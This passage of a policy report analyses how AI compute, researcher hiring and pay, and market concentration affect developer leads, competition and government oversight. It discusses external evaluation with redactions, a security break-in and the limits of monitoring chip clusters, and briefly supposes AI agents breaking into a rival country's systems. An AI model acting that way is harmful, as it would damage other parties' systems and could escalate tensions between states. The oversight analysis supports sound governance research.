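According to the customs figures, countries other than the United States and China received about 18 per cent of the compute added since 2022. Europe shares that with Japan, the Gulf states, Malaysia and everyone else, so its own share must be well below 18 per cent. These countries also do not control all the compute they host. If American companies own at least 78 per cent of the world's compute and only 72 per cent is in the United States, then they own at least a third of the compute in these countries, though the two figures cover slightly different periods. The November export rule may increase American ownership abroad, because it requires licences to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil but exempts qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and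 Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead.

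## Where AI researchers work and move

Researchers are harder to count than chips because "AI researcher" has no agreed definition and frontier developers don't publish staff lists. Analysts therefore rely on records that mostly exist for other purposes.

| Source | Whom it counts | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers | Authors of accepted papers | Researchers who no longer publish |
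| Graduate surveys | New PhDs, by first job | People without a doctorate, and all later moves |
| Online career profiles | Members who list AI skills or jobs | People with no profile or an outdated one |
| Payroll records | Employees whom analysts can match to a paper | Contractors, staff abroad and people who never published |
| Visa records | Foreigners who apply to work in a country | Citizens, permanent residents and people who leave |
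| News reports | Well-known researchers | Nearly everyone else |

Conference papers were long the standard source of data on where AI researchers work and move. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021) describes a count that used about 700 authors from a random set of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, to represent some 5,000 researchers. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) argued that talent was easy to quantify because leading AI research was relatively open. Such research is much less open now. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

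*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what paper counts miss. It links publications to US payroll records for 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021, and compares researchers who left universities for industry with similar ones who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those in industry were publishing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year relative to the comparison group.

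By about 2019, industry employed 68 per cent of the researchers but produced only 32 per cent of the papers. The average researcher in industry therefore wrote about a fifth as many papers as the average one in a university:

(32 ÷ 68) ÷ (68 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.22

Estimating industry's share of researchers from papers would have given less than half the true figure. The payroll data also have limitations. They include only people who have published at least once, count every employer outside higher education as industry, and end before ChatGPT's release.

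### From universities to industry

Industry's share of AI research depends on what is being counted.

| Measure | Place and year | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | United States, 2019 | 68% (48% in 2001) |
| AI papers | United States, about 2019 | 32% |
| AI patents | United States, about 2019 | 95% |
| First jobs of new AI PhDs | US and Canada, 2024 | 65% of 442 (77% of 362 in 2022) |
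| Notable AI models | World, 2025 | 92% of 95 |

The last row gives the AI Index's finding that industry produced more than 90 per cent of notable models. The arithmetic is right, since companies alone made 87 of the 95 models. Universities alone made one, and companies and universities jointly made five. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates, so it could have overlooked some. But the share would fall below 80 per cent only if it had missed at least 14 models from outside industry. The finding is therefore solid, but it mostly reflects who can afford to train such models and is not an estimate of where researchers work.

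Akcigit and colleagues find that the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left universities for industry rose from 4.4 per cent in 2010 to 6.6 per cent in 2021. About 70 per cent of all those who left were still in industry five years later.

After 2017, young researchers moved more often to incumbents, defined as firms at least 20 years old with at least 1,000 employees. The yearly rate of these moves rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while the rate of moves to other employers stayed at 2.6 per cent. Some of the increase may be due to Google, which met the age requirement when it turned 20 in 2018. OpenAI and Anthropic are still too young to count as incumbents.

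New AI PhDs seem to be shifting toward academia. The number taking industry jobs barely changed between 2022 and 2024, from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities.

That conclusion is too strong, because the survey records only first jobs. A graduate who takes a two-year university post and then joins OpenAI still counts as academic. The payroll data cover later departures, but they stop in 2021, just before the graduates' choices began to shift. The trend may have turned since then, and updated payroll records would show whether it has.

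Some researchers also work in both sectors at once. The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 per cent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2017–2021, and these figures miss most consulting work. Professors interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether formal joint posts were becoming rarer.

### Between countries

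The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. The figure is based on data from Zeki, a company that identifies people through their papers, models and other public work. But it seems to describe net flow, which is arrivals minus departures, rather than arrivals alone. A chart in the same chapter shows that net flow, as a 12-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

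Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals fall much less. If 1,000 people arrived and 675 left in one year, and 850 arrived and 824 left a few years later, net flow would have fallen by 92 per cent but arrivals by only 15 per cent. The decline in net flow is still bad news for the United States, but it doesn't show that researchers have stopped coming. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reports that departures now match arrivals, whereas the AI Index's net flow figure for 2025 is still slightly positive.

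LinkedIn profiles show less dramatic shifts. Stanford HAI reports that the United States gained a net 1.2 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members of all occupations in 2025, though another chart in the same chapter puts the gain at 0.9. The two sources even disagree on whether Canada gained AI talent, as LinkedIn's data show, or lost it, as Zeki's do.

Neither source can measure movement between the United States and China, because Zeki's data exclude China and the AI Index gives no LinkedIn figures for it. The best evidence comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which traced 100 Chinese researchers who worked at US organisations and had papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three had gone elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn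 between promise, politics*.

If those 100 were a random sample, the true share who stayed would be between about 79 and 92 per cent. Low (2020) reported a similar earlier finding by Georgetown University researchers that nine in ten Chinese nationals with American AI doctorates stayed for at least five years. Political tension between the United States and China therefore doesn't seem to have driven many established researchers out.

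Even if the United States keeps almost all its current AI researchers, it could end up with fewer than it would otherwise have had, because it may discourage new ones from coming. KrASIA cites a study in which 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. American universities also train many foreigners. In 2024, 55 per cent of people who earned US doctorates in AI software fields were not US residents, and Stanford HAI expects the number of such graduates to fall because the government has revoked student visas and discouraged foreign enrolment.

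### Between frontier developers

No official source records moves between frontier developers. Keenable, an automated tool that searches news coverage, has produced several conflicting counts for January 2025 to August 2026. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists 41 moves, *Meta's 2025 raid on OpenAI gave way to a 2026 scramble* lists 48, and *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* lists 20. These totals can't be used to estimate how many people moved.

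The counts agree more closely on where researchers went. Meta was the destination for 24 of the 41 moves in one count and 12 of the 20 in another, about 60 per cent in both. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the same tool searched much the same news for both counts, and journalists were paying particular attention to Meta's recruitment drive in the summer of 2025.

In 2026, more of the reported moves were to OpenAI and Anthropic. Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the 2017 paper behind most modern language models, left Google for OpenAI in June. Two days later, the Nobel laureate John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, Axios reported. Two more DeepMind researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also went to Anthropic, according to Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so access to chips was evidently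 not enough to keep these researchers.

Start-ups have trouble keeping people too. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines this summer, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. It also describes retention problems at Google and Meta.

### What researchers earn

The most reliable pay figures come from payroll records and predate the current competition for AI researchers. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that the top 1 per cent of AI researchers in US industry earned about $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, both in 2015 dollars. The top 1 per cent in universities earned about $301,000 and $392,000. The gap between industry and universities at this level grew about fivefold, to $1.5 million a year. The figures exclude unexercised stock options, so they probably understate pay at fast-growing companies.

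The famous pay figures from 2025 have much weaker support. Sanders and Schneier write in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science* (2026) that Meta "reportedly" offered one start-up founder $250 million over four years. That is a press report of an offer, not a contract or a payment, and the value of such packages often depends on the share price and how long the person stays. Even if the figure is exact, it describes one negotiation and can't show what researchers typically earn.

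Meta hired prominent people from its rivals. Shengjia Zhao, for example, moved from OpenAI to Meta in June 2025 and became chief scientist of its superintelligence group the next month. What Meta paid most of these hires is unknown.

### Two effects of job moves

Researchers who change jobs can't lawfully take code or documents, but they remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. This knowledge matters more as developers publish less, because hiring becomes one of the few ways to learn what a rival has tried. Moves between developers should therefore shorten the leader's advantage. An employer can slow the spread of knowledge through garden leave, which means paying departing staff to stay at home for some months.

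Evidence for this effect is thin. Meta hired the most researchers in Keenable's counts, yet on 1 September 2026 it was 6.8 months behind the leader on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI, which lost many of those researchers to Meta, was tied for first. Meta might have fallen further behind without these hires, so the gap doesn't show that the hiring failed. A better test would check whether companies adopt a rival's unpublished method soon after hiring someone who worked on it, but that would require internal records.

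High pay has the opposite effect, because only a few companies can afford it. The reported $250 million offer comes to $62.5 million a year if spread evenly over four years. A hundred such packages would have cost Meta $6.25 billion a year, less than 9 per cent of its capital spending in 2025. A single package would cost more each year than the EU AI Office's entire $55 million budget, and the office already struggles to hire. Large companies also use what Sanders and Schneier call "reverse-acquihires", hiring a start-up's best people without buying the start-up.

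A working paper by Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argues that large firms sometimes hire top researchers mainly to keep them away from rivals. *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, questions this explanation and warns that economists too readily interpret puzzling business practices as attempts at monopoly. Researchers may publish less after a move either because they are idle or because their work is secret, so a fall in publications can't settle the question. Akcigit and colleagues find that researchers who join industry produce over six times as many patents, which suggests that most of them are working.

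AI researchers' job moves probably narrow the gaps between rich developers while widening the gap between those developers and the universities, start-ups and regulators that can't match their pay.

### Is talent as concentrated as compute?

Nobody has published a measure of talent that is comparable to the figures for compute. LinkedIn's "AI talent concentration" is the share of a country's members who work in AI or have AI skills (2.1 per cent in Israel in 2025, the highest), and it doesn't show which employers they work for. Tech.co cites a prediction that Google will take "the dominant share of top LLM developers", but this seems doubtful after Google's losses in June.

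The number of notable models an organisation releases is a rough proxy for its share of AI talent. OpenAI made 19 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Across all organisations, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is about 900, near the top of the 325 to 970 range for compute use. This proxy overstates the talent of companies that release many small updates.

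A rough calculation suggests that talent, broadly defined, is less concentrated than compute. Zeki counted 220,520 top AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025. Five frontier developers used about 38 per cent of the world's operating compute at the end of that year. To employ the same share of these people, they would need about 84,000, almost certainly more than their entire research staff. Including other countries would raise that number.

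However, most of those 220,520 people have never helped train a frontier model. If the count included only people who had done so recently, talent would look more concentrated than compute, but only because that definition would exclude nearly everyone who doesn't work for a frontier developer.

A proper measure would need each developer's year-end count of research and engineering staff under one definition, a count of people elsewhere with the same skills, and the previous and next employer of everyone who moved. US payroll data may be the quickest source for part of this, because they already identify each researcher's employer. Census analysts could calculate an HHI across employers and publish it without naming any of them, although confidentiality rules on small groups might limit the detail. They would have to extend the data past 2021 and would still miss staff abroad, including DeepMind's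 in London. They could also weight researchers by pay, since a headcount gives Noam Shazeer the same weight as a new graduate.

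## How compute, competition and oversight affect one another

People who argue about frontier AI often claim that more compute lengthens a developer's lead, that concentration of compute weakens competition and makes oversight easier, and that competition delays oversight.

### More compute and longer leads

A developer with more compute can train larger models and run more experiments at once, so it should reach each level of capability before its rivals. Epoch AI has estimates of both compute use and capability for the end of 2025, so that is a good date for checking this.

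A rough formula predicts how far behind each follower should be. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year, meaning that better methods cut the compute needed for a given score to a sixth. If a follower also triples its compute each year, as the world did in 2025, its effective compute grows 6 × 3 = 18-fold. Then:

lag in years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(18)

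The table compares this prediction with the time since OpenAI first scored more than a point above each rival's best model, counted to 31 December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | Best ECI score | Predicted lag | Measured lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 154.7 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 153.4 | 0.4 months | 0.7 months |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 149.6 | 1.6 months | 0.7 months |
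| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 147.1 | 4.3 months | 4.8 months |

The table leaves out Meta, whose Muse Spark did not come out until April 2026. The other four rank in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

The data are too rough to give this close match much weight. The compute estimates are so uncertain that SpaceXAI's predicted lag could be anywhere from 2.4 to 5.7 months. The estimates also include chips used to serve customers, which accounted for about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The ranking changes quickly, too. On 17 November, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, Google's best model was four points behind OpenAI's and no better than Anthropic's.

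By September 2026, the laboratories' compute no longer matched their models' performance. Google DeepMind had used a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet its best model was now about six months behind. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But by the formula, a six-month lag would require Google DeepMind to have less than a quarter of Anthropic's compute, which is hard to believe because Google owns more AI chips than any other company.

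SemiAnalysis' *gemini is cooked but gcp is cooking* blamed Google's lag on departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor allocation of compute, and put the company's odds of reaching the frontier again at zero. That forecast failed within weeks, when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported on 30 September that Google's new model had tied with GPT-6 Astra. Argon was Google's first model above its cheaper Flash line in more than seven months, so part of its measured lag came from the time between releases. Google's case suggests that a developer with plentiful compute can still fall behind, but the compute may help it recover.

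Developers disagree about what drives progress. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Google DeepMind had earlier credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". By late November, however, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Each company's explanation also suits its own position, since Google has the most chips and Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently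 than its rivals.

Kaplan's view of progress could be right without weakening the case for compute. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a guess that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and sixfold algorithmic gains with a tripling of compute would put the algorithmic share at 62 per cent. But if every developer learned the same methods at the same time, compute would explain all the differences between developers, even if algorithms explained most of the progress.

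Compute also helps developers find better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37 per cent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributed 80 per cent of the company's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli's calculation lowers that to less than half, because Anthropic had good reason to expand its research compute at the same time. Large developers may also gain more from the same idea. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a method that multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small training run and by 4 in a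 very large one.

Followers can offset some of this advantage by copying. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Less than five months later, DeepSeek's V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4's score with less than a hundredth of the compute. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, that would explain only a factor of two over that time. However, Epoch AI labels its estimate speculative, and Grok 4 may be unusually inefficient. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched GPT-5 after 260 days with about a seventh of the compute, and general progress explains all but a factor of two of that saving. The rest could come from tuning to the benchmarks or from copying, since a follower knows which approaches worked, can hire people who used them, and can train on a stronger model's answers.

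When a company adopts a new method may matter more than its compute. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, OpenAI's pace of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company took the lead after its pace increased. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

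Falling costs reduce the value of a lead. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a customer $100 on today's best model would cost about $28 six months later. The estimate covers the cost of running a model, so it doesn't show that followers can train one sooner, but the falling cost limits how long the leader can charge a high price.

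### Few rivals or many

In ordinary markets, a few large sellers may compete less fiercely than many small ones, because each can see what the others do and all of them profit from holding back. Having fewer, larger AI developers could similarly lead to more caution, because three developers could agree on a minimum testing period more easily than thirty, and a rich company can survive a delay that would bankrupt a start-up.

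Most formal models predict that risk rises with the number of rivals. Fudenberg and Koh can't test this because their model always has two firms, the fewest a race can have. But even with only two, in one version of the model racing remains a stable outcome when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can develop AI.

Prices show little sign that competition at the frontier is weak. Google launched Argon at half price. Artificial Analysis found that Argon cost $1.99 per task, compared with $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra, even though Argon used more than twice as many tokens. At full price, Argon would have cost $3.98 per task. According to Faisal, Google then released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

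Shared ownership doesn't seem to have weakened competition either. Google owns part of Anthropic and earns rent from it, so it could have favoured its cloud business over its own laboratory, and SemiAnalysis thought it had. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to support frontier development, according to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese report on the interview. Pichai had investors and staff to reassure, but Argon's performance makes his account more believable.

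Companies that compete hard can still agree on safety. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Four people could hardly have represented the industry if it consisted of fifty equal companies. However, expressing support does not commit a company to slowing down, and an agreement to slow down could also stop newcomers from catching up. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits.

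None of this evidence compares how careful developers are when they have few rivals with how careful they are when they have many. The number of developers at the top of Artificial Analysis' index rose from two to three in September 2026, but nobody has published testing times that would show whether the two already there became less careful.

### Watching a few companies

A regulator can watch five companies much more closely than 500, and large data centres are hard to hide from satellites. The small number of leading developers has already helped. The White House needed only six companies to sign its Accord, and METR assessed the internal models of four leading developers in one exercise. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. There are probably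 too few qualified evaluators to do this at hundreds of companies.

However, an overseer with only a few companies to study depends heavily on each one's cooperation. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's October assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material, but this concern about competitors left readers unable to check them.

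Governments have more power than METR. In June, for example, the US government made Anthropic switch off two models. But using that power disrupts a country's businesses and agencies if they rely on two or three suppliers. A company can also threaten to withhold products from a smaller market.

Efficient training makes concentration less useful for oversight. Several proposed international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips, and backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute is bad news for these agreements. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days, assuming the same chip speed and efficiency as the hypothetical run in the first section. The 20 million H100e that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025 would be enough for nearly 700 such clusters. After another year of sixfold progress, an equally capable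 model would need fewer than 5,000 chips.

According to IT之家, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. He also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training data, so it is unclear how he knows this.

Inventing a new method takes far more compute than one training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Tadepalli therefore favours regulating total research compute, which would still cover a small number of companies. The approach would work for developers that advance the frontier but much less well for those that copy them.

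Open-weight models are the hardest problem for this kind of oversight. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just below even the EU's threshold, and the model performs about as well as GPT-5. Anyone can run it on rented chips. Watching the leading companies therefore gives governments roughly four to six months before outsiders can run similar models unsupervised.

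Oversight can fail even where compute is concentrated, and the break-in at Hugging Face is the best example. OpenAI was one of the most closely watched AI companies, yet its staff took 22 days from the first security alert to recognise the problem. Regulators knew which company to watch, but they had no access to the alerts.

### Fear of falling behind

Governments also compete, and one that expects other countries to regulate lightly may postpone rules for its own companies to keep them from falling behind foreign competitors.

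In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, President Trump argued that the United States is in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win it. His administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan is titled *Winning the Race*. European leaders have similar worries about regulating ahead of other countries, according to the New York Times.

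These statements show the reasons governments give, which may not be their real ones, since anyone who opposes a rule for other reasons can cite a foreign rival. The order also caused less delay than it might have, since California's law took effect on schedule a few weeks later.

Rivalry can also make governments act faster. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, almost two months before ChatGPT came out. Its June 2026 directive barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's models came three days after the models' release. Rivalry may delay rules that burden a country's own companies but speed up rules meant to keep technology from foreigners.

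China doesn't fit even that version neatly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, although Chinese developers were behind American ones. But the measures mostly govern what public chatbots may produce, and the Chinese government had a separate reason to act quickly because it wanted political control over content. The EU also passed a broad AI law while its developers were behind, then postponed part of it.

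The 2026 talks between the United States and China are a partial counterexample. After a September summit, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

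US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned such an agreement.

The talks show that the two biggest rivals can discuss limits while they compete. But none of these statements sets a rule that developers must follow, so they fall short of what Liu counts as a substantive response. Washington also announced its restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. An incident channel could still be useful if one country's AI agents broke into the other's systems, because a quick explanation might stop officials from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack.

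### How strong each link is

In the table, "shown" would mean that the evidence rules out the main alternative explanations, and "suggestive" means that the evidence fits the link but also fits another explanation.

| Proposed link | Grade | Data that could change the grade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute gives a longer lead | Suggestive | Each developer's research compute and best internal model at several dates |
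| Concentration softens competition | Untested | The same developers' testing times as the number of close rivals changes |
| Concentration makes oversight easier | Suggestive | The share of serious incidents that regulators detect at large and small developers |
| Competition lengthens governance lag | Suggestive | Government records of why officials delayed particular rules |
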